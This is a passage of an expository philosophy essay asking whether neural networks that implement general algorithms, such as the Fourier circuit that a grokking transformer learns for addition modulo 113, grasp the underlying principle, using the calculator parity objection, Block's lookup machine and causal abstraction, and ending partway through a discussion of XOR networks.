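# Does implementing a general algorithm amount to grasping a principle?

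## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers have long distinguished carrying out a procedure from understanding why it works. A pupil can do long division for years without knowing why the steps give the right answer. Some artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, shift during training from memorising examples to using a compact procedure that gets every case right. Philosophers now disagree about whether such a network has grasped the principle behind the cases or only executes a procedure, as a pocket calculator does.

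The best-studied case is a small one, modular addition, in which sums start again from zero on reaching a fixed number called the modulus, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 gives 2, and with a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 gives 13. A person could get that 13 in at least three ways.

Someone asked to add 55 and 71 modulo 113 could look up the answer in a table. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so a large enough sheet of paper could hold all the answers. She would find row 55 and column 71 and read off the entry, without needing to know that the entries have anything to do with addition.

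She could run a procedure that adds the two numbers in the ordinary way, then subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. The same steps work for every pair, so she can throw the sheet away. But she can still follow them from an instruction card without thinking about why they work.

Or she could see why the answer must be 13. She could picture the numbers from 0 to 112 as positions round a circle, and adding as stepping forward. Starting at 0, 55 steps and then 71 more make 126 steps. The first 113 make a complete lap and bring her back to 0, so the remaining 13 steps take her to 13. In symbols, if *a* + *b* = 113*q* + *c*, with *c* between 0 and 112, then *q* is the number of complete laps and *c* is the answer. Someone who sees this can also tell, without working anything out, that 56 + 70 must give 13 too, and that a circle of 114 positions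 would have made the answer 12.

All of these routes end at the same number, so a correct answer does not reveal the route. A lookup table stores separate input-output pairs with no shared procedure behind them, and sometimes its failures make this obvious. In *Artificial Addition* (Read the Sequences), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world whose pocket calculators contain only a giant list of sums that experts typed in by hand, for numbers up to one hundred. Philosophers there complain that the machines only simulate addition, and they have a point, since entering two hundred plus two hundred produces an error message. The calculators fail because ordinary addition has inputs beyond any finite list. Modular addition with a fixed modulus has finitely many inputs, so a full table, here 12,769 entries, would never be wrong. Researchers who want to know whether a network has learned a table or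 a procedure therefore hold some sums out of its training and then examine its internal workings.

### Networks, weights, training and tokens

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its layers turn input numbers into output numbers by multiplying them by weights, adding the results and applying a fixed non-linear step. The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. The program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often many thousands of times over the same examples. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not set the weights by hand. The trained weights encode the procedure that the network follows, and finding out what that procedure is takes separate research.

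Networks that process language work on tokens, which are units of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a numeral. These networks are usually transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers, pass the lists through their layers and return a probability for every token that might come next. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that this description is correct but fits a network with a robust general procedure and a network with a fragile shortcut equally well.

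Neel Nanda and colleagues trained the network that does modular addition, a tiny transformer, in 2023. Each number is a single token, so the network receives 55 as one symbol and has no separate digits to add in columns. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) retell the experiment in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Nanda's team gave the network sums with their answers, but never the rules of addition or the meaning of the modulus. It soon got all the training sums right but still did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Inside the network, the team found a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. This one, the Fourier circuit, turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

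### Function, algorithm and principle

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever process produces it. Addition modulo 113 pairs (55, 71) with 13, (100, 20) with 7, and so on through all 12,769 cases. The sheet of paper, the instruction card and the circle all compute this one function. For some purposes the function is all that matters. In the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, the philosopher Robert Cummins writes, "To add is to be described by the plus function". On that account, explaining an adding machine means explaining why the description fits it.

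An algorithm is a definite sequence of steps that computes a function, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, adding the right-hand column of 55 + 71 means adding 5 and 1. Most adults recall that the answer is 6. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) gives a slower method for single digits, which puts the numbers in two registers and repeatedly moves one unit from the first to the second until the first is empty. The registers then hold (5, 1), (4, 2), (3, 3), (2, 4), (1, 5) and finally (0, 6).

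To implement an algorithm, a system must have internal states whose causal relations match the algorithm's steps, and producing the same outputs is not enough. In a machine that moves units from one register to another, for example, one physical state must correspond to the shrinking first number and another to the growing second number, and each subtraction from the first must go with an addition to the second. Behavioural tests alone cannot show that a system meets this requirement. Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a language model's inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence about the mechanism between them.

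A principle is the general fact or rule that unifies a range of cases and explains why each comes out as it does. For modular addition, it is the fact that whole laps don't change the result. The instruction card gives the steps of an algorithm but leaves this fact out. A thought experiment of Douglas Hofstadter's, which *Beyond World Models* (2025) takes up, shows a wider gap between knowing the steps and knowing the principle. A computer built from falling dominoes tests whether 641 is prime. An observer could track every domino through the whole run and still miss that 641 is prime, the fact that explains the pattern. But this observer watches the procedure from outside, and the example leaves open what a system would need to have inside it for the principle to be its own.

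The neuroscientist David Marr drew similar distinctions in the 1970s. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, held that the nervous system needs to be described at nearly independent levels, including the nature of the computation, the algorithms that implement it and the hardware. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of University of Edinburgh course notes, applies the scheme to a cash register. The top level is the theory of addition, with rules such as commutativity (the order of the numbers makes no difference). The next level is the algorithm of adding the least significant digits first and carrying, and the bottom level is the wires and transistors. Marr's top level includes both what the machine computes and the laws that make the answers right. We need to separate the two here, because everyone agrees that the network computes the function, and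 the dispute is over how it relates to the laws.

Understanding a principle requires more than acting in accord with it. A falling stone acts in accord with the law of gravitation but does not grasp it. "Grasping" refers to whatever more is required, and philosophers disagree about what that is.

### The argument and the calculator

The case for the network comes down to a short argument:

1. The network implements a general algorithm for a range of cases.
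2. That algorithm embodies the principle that unifies the cases.
3. To embody a principle and apply it to new cases is to grasp it.
4. So the network grasps the principle.

This argument condenses a position that Beckmann and Queloz defend at length under the name "principled understanding". If "embody" means the same thing in the second and third steps, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first premise is a claim about the inside of a particular network, which experiments can confirm or refute. The second connects an algorithm with a principle, and it would be false if a system could take all the right steps while the reason they are right played no part in it. The third is a claim about what grasping is, which measurements of the network can't settle on their own.

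Like the network, a pocket calculator implements a general algorithm, in this case for addition, and correctly answers sums that nobody has keyed in before. Its algorithm works because of the laws of addition, so if the Fourier circuit embodies the principle behind modular sums, it is hard to see why the calculator's circuitry would not embody the principle behind ordinary ones. The third step then implies that the calculator grasps the principle of addition, which few people believe. This is the parity objection. The calculator seems to satisfy every premise that the network satisfies, so anyone who credits the network with grasping its principle must either credit the calculator too or point to a difference between them.

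Hauser and Rapaport held a very similar debate in 1991, published as *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (2005). Larry Hauser argued that his pocket calculator thinks, because it calculates and calculating is thinking. Any standard that excludes the calculator, he argued, either excludes people too or is one that nobody could check in anyone but themselves. His argument does not by itself show that a calculator grasps anything, because he counts a single kind of mental state as enough for thinking, and grasping a principle takes more than that. But his demand that a standard apply to people and machines alike also holds for standards of understanding.

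John Searle also treated computers and adding machines alike, but he reached the opposite conclusion. In 1980 he wrote, as quoted on the site Quotewise, that a programmed computer understands as much as a car or an adding machine does, "exactly nothing". Treating the two alike therefore does not settle whether both grasp something or neither does.

There are three ways to respond. One is to accept that calculators grasp a little. Sloman's 1985 conference paper, *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, held that even computers without any artificial-intelligence software have a significant subset of the characteristics of human understanding, and that arguing over whether machines *really* understand is arguing over definitions. William Rapaport, replying to Hauser, allowed that a calculator thinks in a weak sense of the word, but found the claim unexciting in that sense. Anyone who takes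 this view has to say whether the network grasps more than a calculator and, if so, how much more.

Another response is to reject a premise. Searle's best-known argument bears on the third. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, a man in a room follows a program for answering Chinese messages. His replies convince the people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. If Searle is right, running the correct procedure is never enough for understanding. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, objected at an earlier step. He denied that computers process numerical information in the true sense, because symbols carry information only if they have some relevance for whoever manipulates them. On that view, it is doubtful that anything inside the calculator or the network is about numbers. A milder objector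 grants that the network has tacit knowledge, meaning that the causal structure behind its skill embodies a rule that is not available as a belief, but denies that this is enough for grasping.

The remaining response adds a condition to the third premise, so that embodying a principle and applying it to new cases counts as grasping it only if that condition is also met. To answer the parity objection in the network's favour, the network must meet the condition and the calculator must fail it. If both meet it, the objection stands, and if both fail it, neither grasps its principle. Philosophers and researchers have proposed several such conditions.

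The most modest condition is generality, which requires the algorithm to cover a wide enough range of cases, or to work whatever the cases are about. Others require explanation, meaning that the system has some hold on why the answers come out as they do. Queloz and Beckmann list accounts on which understanding means tracking the factors that an outcome depends on, and accounts on which it means bringing many cases under one rule. A third group requires abilities, such as giving the reason for an answer or working out what would follow if the reason were different. Transfer requires a system to reliably use what it learned on one task in a task of a different form or kind. Self-access is the ability to represent, report or revise the method one uses. The last condition is about history, or how the system got its method. The network acquired its method through training on examples, while engineers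 built the calculator's method in. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, gives a reason to treat this condition with care, because a system that can use a map need not be able to make one, and similarly a network that has acquired one method may be unable to acquire the next.

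## How a small network learns to add on a circle

The first premise in the case for the network is that it implements a general algorithm. Most of the evidence comes from research on very small transformers, a line of work that began at OpenAI in 2021.

### A late jump in accuracy

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables. Each table held the results of one operation on pairs of symbols, such as addition or division modulo 97, with some entries hidden during training. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations in which it appeared.

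In their most dramatic run, on division modulo 97, the network trained on half of the table and got nearly all the training entries right in under 1,000 steps. It improved very little on the hidden entries until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get almost all of them right. The team called this late jump "grokking", a word from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it completely. In machine learning, the word describes only the shape of an accuracy curve.

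The delay was longest when the network had barely enough training data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries available, removing one percentage point of the data raised the typical waiting time by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on the training and hidden entries rose more or less together. On one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks only memorised the training entries, even when these made up 95% of the table.

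Of the changes to training that the team tried, weight decay helped the most. It shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most of the alternatives.

The team also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. The numbers formed a ring, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a path around it. This suggested that the network had learned the circular structure of the task, but the plot doesn't show how the network uses the weights to work out an answer.

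### The network for sums modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to find the procedure a small network uses to add. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training sums, and weight decay shrank each weight by about a thousandth per epoch.

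The team ran the experiment five times from different random starting weights, and each time accuracy on the unseen sums jumped long after the network had fitted the training sums.

The network reads the two numbers and an equals sign as three tokens. It turns each number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. Four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, then combine the two embeddings at the equals sign. The result passes through 512 neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The output weights turn the neurons' values into a score for each of the 113 possible answers, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

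### Adding by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle on a circle. The number *a* goes to the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and 2π is a full turn. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets the angle between consecutive numbers. With *k* = 1, each number is about 3.2 degrees past the one before, and the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once. With *k* = 50, each number is about 159 degrees past the one before.

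The embedding represents the angle by its two coordinates on the circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.

The attention heads and neurons then multiply these coordinates together and combine the products according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

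The results are the coordinates of the sum. The network has added the angles without representing *a* + *b* as an ordinary number. It also doesn't need to subtract 113, because 113 steps around the circle make a whole number of turns, which brings an angle back to where it started.

To choose an answer, the network compares this position with the position of every candidate *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

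The values cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) don't depend on *a* or *b*, so the network can store them in its output weights and make the comparison using only multiplication by those weights and addition. The score is 1 when *c* lies at the same angle as *a* + *b*, and it falls as the two move apart. The network computes these scores at several frequencies at once, adds them up for each candidate, and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

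### 55 + 71, worked through

At *k* = 1, 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.997, 0.083) and (−0.692, −0.722), with the cosine first. The first identity gives 0.690 + 0.060 = 0.750 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives −0.058 + 0.719 = 0.662 for the sine (the last digits differ slightly because of rounding). These are the coordinates of 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. Adding the angles directly gives 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4.

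The correct candidate, 13, therefore scores exactly 1. Its neighbour 12 is only 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.9985, just 0.0015 less.

With a different frequency, a different candidate nearly ties with the right answer. At *k* = 50 the neighbour 12 is 159 degrees from the right answer, 13, and scores −0.94. But 52 steps of 159.3 degrees come to almost exactly 23 full turns, so the candidate 65, which is 52 places from 13, now scores 0.9985. Any single frequency has near-ties like this, but never exact ones, because a candidate *d* places from the right answer ties with it only if *k* × *d* is a multiple of 113, and 113 is prime. With a modulus of 112, the frequency 14 would give the same score to candidates 8 places apart, since 14 × 8 = 112.

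Adding the two frequencies together separates the candidates:

| Candidate | *k* = 1 | *k* = 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.9985 | −0.935 | 0.06 |
| 65 | −0.969 | 0.9985 | 0.03 |
| 22 | 0.877 | 0.994 | 1.87 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 22 and 4, each nine places from 13, and the margin has grown from 0.0015 to 0.13. Nanda's network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

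The size of the margin matters because the network has to turn scores into confident probabilities. To make 13 a hundred times as probable as 12 using only *k* = 1, it would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. With the five frequencies, doubling the scores is enough. Large multipliers need large weights, which weight decay penalises. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason trained networks use several frequencies.

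### The evidence inside the network

Nanda and colleagues checked this description against the weights mainly with the Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. A list of 113 values has 56 possible frequencies. Random weights would contain a bit of each, but the trained embedding contained only six to any noticeable degree, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them.

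The neurons and output weights showed the same pattern. A formula with a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well. The output weights read ten quantities from the neurons, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. If the network uses the algorithm, these should be cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and those formulas accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in each.

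A pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so the team also disabled parts of the network, a method called ablation. They measured the effect by the loss, the measure of error in training, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7, while the trained network's loss on unseen sums was 0.00000024.

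When the team removed the ten directions that the output weights read, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also clearly hurt performance. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so whatever lay outside them was mostly noise. If the network had been relying on a stored table spread across many frequencies, this last removal should have made its performance much worse.

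The description is an approximation. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency formula well. But when the team replaced the 433 neurons that do fit with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. Whether a match this close is enough to say that the network implements the algorithm is partly a philosophical question.

The other four networks used the same procedure, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. Networks trained on larger shares of the table, networks with two layers, and networks adding modulo 53 and 109 also used it. Every network that trained with weight decay and got unseen sums right used some version of the algorithm, although later researchers found networks of other designs that use the circle differently.

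Pearce and colleagues found the same algorithm in a 24-neuron network that added modulo 67 and had no attention heads. The network used frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. They also trained a small network without weight decay that started to generalise and then went back to memorising, even though its embeddings had a regular wave pattern. This is a good reason to trust the ablations more than the wave patterns alone.

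### What happened before the jump

The accuracy curve suggests that the network memorised for thousands of epochs and then suddenly found the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues tested this by applying two new measures to the network at different points in training.

The first is restricted loss. The team took the network at some point in training, deleted everything from its scores except the five frequencies it would end up using, and measured the loss. This shows how well the Fourier circuit would do by itself at that point. The other is excluded loss, for which the team deleted only those five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. The loss should hardly rise if the network answers from memory, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, but it should be high if the network relies on the circuit.

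These measures show three phases of training. For about the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training sums, and deleting the five frequencies made little difference.

The circuit formed between epoch 1,400 and about epoch 9,400, while performance on both training and unseen sums stayed flat. Excluded loss rose steadily during this period, which means the network was relying less on memory and more on the circuit for sums it already got right. Restricted loss began to fall, and the weights shrank overall.

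The cleanup phase ran from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The network already had a working circuit, so the memorised material was of little use but made the weights larger, and weight decay removed it. That material had also been interfering with the answers to unseen sums, so accuracy on those sums rose sharply during cleanup, after the network had built the algorithm.

The researchers can calculate these measures only if they already know which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can use them to describe a jump afterwards but could not have used them to predict when it would come.

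### Why the network generalises, and why so late

Nanda and colleagues suggested that a memorising network needs more weight for every extra example, while the circuit needs the same amount however many examples there are. With enough examples, the circuit can fit the data with less weight, so weight decay favours it. Memorising comes first because it is easier to reach by small adjustments.

They offered this as speculation, but their results fit it. Networks that saw 60% or more of the table generalised immediately, while those that saw only 10 or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. With a modulus of 53, where there are far fewer sums to memorise, the network generalised only after the team raised the weight decay fivefold.

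Weight decay itself may not be essential. Nanda's networks never generalised without weight decay or a substitute for it, such as randomly switching off neurons during training. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay. Nanda's team suspected that instabilities in the training method can have a similar effect to weight decay.

The delay also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced it to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, but loss on new cases is low only in a middle range. A network whose weights start out too large can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink into that range. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) supports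 a similar picture. In its simulation of modular addition, training loss was exactly zero throughout, yet the network began to generalise after about 1,000 steps and formed circles as it did so.

By 2026 researchers were also shortening the delay by changing the network's design, and *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) tested combinations of these changes in 960 training runs. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that studies of the finished circuits had not explained why grokking takes so long, and proposes a law to explain it.

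None of this explains why training produces waves in particular. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this question in a simpler network that adds modulo 23, with one layer of 512 neurons and no attention heads. Each neuron receives one weight for *a* and one for *b*, adds them and applies its non-linear step. After training, each neuron's weights follow a single wave.

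Their analysis also shows how a network that mostly adds can multiply. Suppose a neuron adds two waves, cos(*wa* + φ) and cos(*wb* + φ), and squares the total. The phase φ sets where along the circle each wave peaks. The square contains the product 2 cos(*wa* + φ) cos(*wb* + φ), which equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)). So the neuron produces a wave in *a* + *b* with twice the original phase. He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights had exactly this doubled phase, which is necessary for the neuron to favour the right answer.

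Their network's neurons replace negative values with zero instead of squaring, but the effect is similar. When the researchers swapped in squaring after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. Swapping in cubing, which produces no such product, reduced it to about 4%, roughly chance.

Each neuron also adds unwanted terms that depend on its own phase. Within each frequency, the neurons' phases are spread evenly round the circle, so most of these terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Some error remains even in the ideal case. The candidates equal to twice *a* and twice *b* get a boost half as large as the right answer's, so the right answer still wins.

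Each neuron's single frequency comes from its random starting weights. Any list of 23 weights breaks down into 11 waves plus a constant, so a neuron starts as a faint mixture of all 11. Training strengthens the waves in parallel, and a wave grows faster if it is stronger or if its output phase is closer to double its input phase. The wave that starts with the best combination of strength and alignment comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. It would explain why different runs end up with different frequencies, though their proof assumes squaring neurons, very small starting weights and training on the whole table.

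They also trained the network with a quarter of the table held out, and their results on memorising differed slightly from Nanda's. By the end of the memorising stage, their network got all the training sums right, along with unseen sums that were training sums in reverse order, because its design treats *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* alike. It failed on every other unseen sum. But each neuron already had a dominant wave, mixed with noise from other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise, quickly at first and slowly later. In this network, the memorised solution was a distorted version of the circuit, whereas Nanda's network did not use its final frequencies while it was memorising. The two networks differ in design, modulus and share of training data, and it is unclear from the sources which of these explains the different results.

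Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that He and colleagues assume part of what they want to explain by describing the weights as waves from the outset. Wang's team starts from the training data instead. In the table for modular addition, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the start. The only patterns that keep their shape under all such shifts are waves that fit a whole number of times into the row. They show that, when the weights are small, the shifts control how training changes them, so the waves come from the structure of the sums.

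In this account, neurons survive weight decay only if one frequency in them grows fast enough, and the rest shrink towards zero. The team also tested weight decay on data containing mistakes by giving the network random answers for 10% of its training sums. Without weight decay, the network learned every training answer, including the random ones, and got none of the unseen sums right. With a little weight decay, it learned the random answers and also got almost all the unseen sums right. With five times as much, it still got the unseen sums right but no longer reproduced the random answers.

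## Implementing an algorithm versus matching its outputs

The first premise is that the network implements a general algorithm. Correct answers alone can't establish this, because a machine could produce them all by looking them up.

### Machines that look up their answers

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used such a machine to attack a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing Test. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so impressed his secretary that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore considered a stricter standard with no judge, under which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone might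 say to it.

His machine would meet even this standard. As Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains, the idea depends on a conversation of limited length having only finitely many grammatical sentences to choose from. In principle, then, programmers could write out every sensible conversation of, say, an hour. The machine finds one that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. Block concluded that it has no intelligence at all, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of internal processing that produces it. He doesn't require that processing to resemble ours. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

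*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, whatever its internal processes. That may be right about conversation, but behaviour can't distinguish a full lookup table for modular addition from a perfect adder.

The calculators in Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* are tables too. The copy on GreaterWrong includes mock comments from people in that world, who suggest remedies other than an algorithm. Some want to hire more people to type in sums, and others want the machine to pick up sums from the web or are waiting for more computing power. One cites "John Searle's Chinese Calculator Experiment" to argue that no machine could really add. Yudkowsky argues that the calculators play back knowledge that somebody else generated. A real processor can add large numbers because it represents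 each one as an ordered structure of 32 bits, whereas in the parable "thirty-seven" is a label with no parts. The network that adds modulo 113 also started from such labels and had to learn a structure for them.

A table and an algorithm differ in what causes their answers. One machine might add three digits by looking up all three at once in a list of 1,000 entries. Each answer comes from its own entry, so changing one entry spoils only one answer. Another machine might add the first two digits and then the third, passing through a state that stands for the subtotal. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, and the machine handles them all the same way from there.

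### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a system has the internal structure of an algorithm. It treats the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and looks for a map, written τ, that translates the network's states into values of those variables. The map must also work for changes. If someone alters a state of the network and lets it carry on, the result must be what the algorithm predicts for the matching change to its own variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

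τ(Run(network with change *i*)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(*i*))

Here ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the change first and then run the algorithm. The two sides must agree for every change that ω covers. This is a much stronger requirement than matching outputs, because the algorithm must also match what would have happened if the network's internal states had been different.

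To make such a change, researchers set an internal value by hand and let the rest of the computation run as usual. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a tiny network that evaluates a logical formula. On the input "false, true", one internal value is −0.34 and the output is −1.2, which counts as false. Setting the internal value to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as true. Setting the matching variable in the formula to "true" also changes the formula's result from false to true.

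### Swapping a subtotal between two sums

A value set by hand may be one that the network would never produce, so researchers often copy a state from a run on another input instead. This is called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the subtotal at some internal location, and then adds the third.

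To test this, they would first run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6. Then they would run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the state at the location that is supposed to hold the subtotal. Finally, they would run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite that location with the recorded state. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, while the third digit is still 3, so the network should output 12 rather than 6 or 15.

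One successful swap isn't enough. The network would also output 12 if the location held the sum of the first and third digits, because 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. A better choice for the second input is (2, 4, 7), for which every hypothesis about the location predicts a different answer:

| What the location holds | Answer after swapping in (4, 5, 6) | Answer after swapping in (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
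| First digit | 9 | 7 |
| Second digit | 9 | 8 |
| Third digit | 9 | 10 |
| First + second | 12 | 9 |
| First + third | 12 | 11 |
| Second + third | 12 | 12 |
| All three | 15 | 13 |

A complete test checks the prediction on every pair of inputs, which means a million swaps for three digits. For larger sets of inputs, researchers sample the swaps and report the share that come out as predicted, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

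An older method, probing, trains a separate program to read a quantity off the network's internal states. Geiger, Lu and colleagues object that a probe finds only correlations, and they construct a network in which a probe detects information that has no effect on the output. They also used swaps to compare two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "not every". One network, built on the language model BERT, got 88% right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the step-by-step logic that had generated the answers. The other got 46% right, and swaps showed no such structure in it.

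But swaps can't distinguish a subtotal from two digits stored side by side. Suppose a machine has a table with 100 rows, one for each pair of first digits, and ten columns for the third digit. On (4, 5, 6), a pointer selects row (4, 5). If we copy that pointer into the run on (1, 2, 3), the machine reads row (4, 5), column 3, and outputs 12. If we map each row to the sum of its two digits, so that row (4, 5) stands for 9, every swap comes out as predicted. So by the definition, this table implements "add the first two, then add the third".

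That happens because the definition requires the states to depend on one another in the right way but doesn't specify how the machine carries out each step. Damaging the machine would reveal that it uses a table. If someone changes the entry in row (4, 5), column 3, the machine gets 4 + 5 + 3 wrong but still gets 2 + 7 + 3 right. In a machine with a single state for the subtotal 9, damaging the step that adds 3 to it would make both sums wrong. A claim that a machine implements an algorithm is therefore always about the algorithm as described at a particular level of detail.

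### When the map can be anything

A trained network usually spreads each variable across many neurons that it shares with other variables, so a map has to recombine the neurons' values to recover the variable. The simplest way to do this is a rotation, which treats the values as the coordinates of a point and chooses new axes.

Psychologists have used one task to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of neurons in a trained network, but could do so after a rotation.

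Some networks may store information in more complicated ways, which is a reason to allow more complicated maps. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof covers swaps of the kind described above. It assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output.

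If a layer's state still identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover that input and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. When someone changes a variable, the map can supply a state that leads the network to the output the algorithm predicts. The map is then doing the computation that the network was supposed to do, and it could do the same for a rival algorithm.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem, arguing that on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. David Chalmers replied that to run a program, a system must also have parts whose causal relations match the program's. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter's result is stronger than the older arguments because it holds even when the causal relations have to match.

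Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map achieved over 80% accuracy on swaps in an untrained network. They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm identifies which of two word orders the sentence has and picks the name accordingly. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, though only the larger models ever learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

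With rotations, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring rotations, though this result makes rotations tempting to trust. Allowing only simple maps may make us miss a real algorithm that the network encodes in a complicated way, but if we allow any map, we will find every algorithm in every network.

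Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" holds. Their maps only sorted neuron values into zeros and ones, and the networks were small enough to search very thoroughly.

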